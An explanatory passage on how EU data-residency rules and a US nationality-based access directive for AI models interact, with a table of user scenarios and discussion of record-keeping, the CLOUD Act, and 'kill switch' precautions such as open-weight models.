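A data residency rule restricts where a provider may process or store information, while an access rule restricts who may use the model. A customer can satisfy one and still break the other, as these examples show. The last column uses the government's reading of the June directive, under which an answer counts as an export.

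| User | Where the model runs | Satisfies an EU-only processing rule? | Permitted without a licence on 13 June? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | Virginia | No | Yes |
| French engineer in New York on a temporary visa | Virginia | No | No |
| German bank's staff in Frankfurt | Frankfurt | Yes | No |
| German bank's staff in Frankfurt | Virginia | No | No |

The German bank could not have avoided the June directive by changing regions. If its regulator required processing in Europe, Anthropic would have needed a copy of the weights there, and the directive required a licence both for that copy and for the bank's use of it. Running the model in Virginia instead would have broken the European rule, and the bank would still have needed a licence as a foreign person. Even a US citizen on a business trip to Paris might have needed one, because the directive covered any destination as well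 as any foreign person.

The rules also conflict on record-keeping. European data-protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. A nationality rule gives them a reason to collect passports and visas, and to keep proof of each check in case they are accused of breaking the rule. Zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't avoid this conflict, because it covers the content of prompts and not the records of who holds an account.

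Lawfare distinguishes a government's power to demand data held abroad, which it calls the "long arm", from the power to cut off a service, which it calls the "kill switch". European officials often treat these dangers as one. According to Lawfare, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, singled out the US CLOUD Act when explaining why American providers would struggle to meet the strictest new sovereignty requirements.

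The precautions differ too. Encrypting stored records with keys that only the customer holds can protect them against a demand for data, but it can't keep a model running after an order to switch it off. To keep a model running after such an order, the bank needs one that doesn't depend on an American provider, such as an open-weight model on its own machines. That model might be less capable than Fable 5, and the bank would have to supply its own safeguards.
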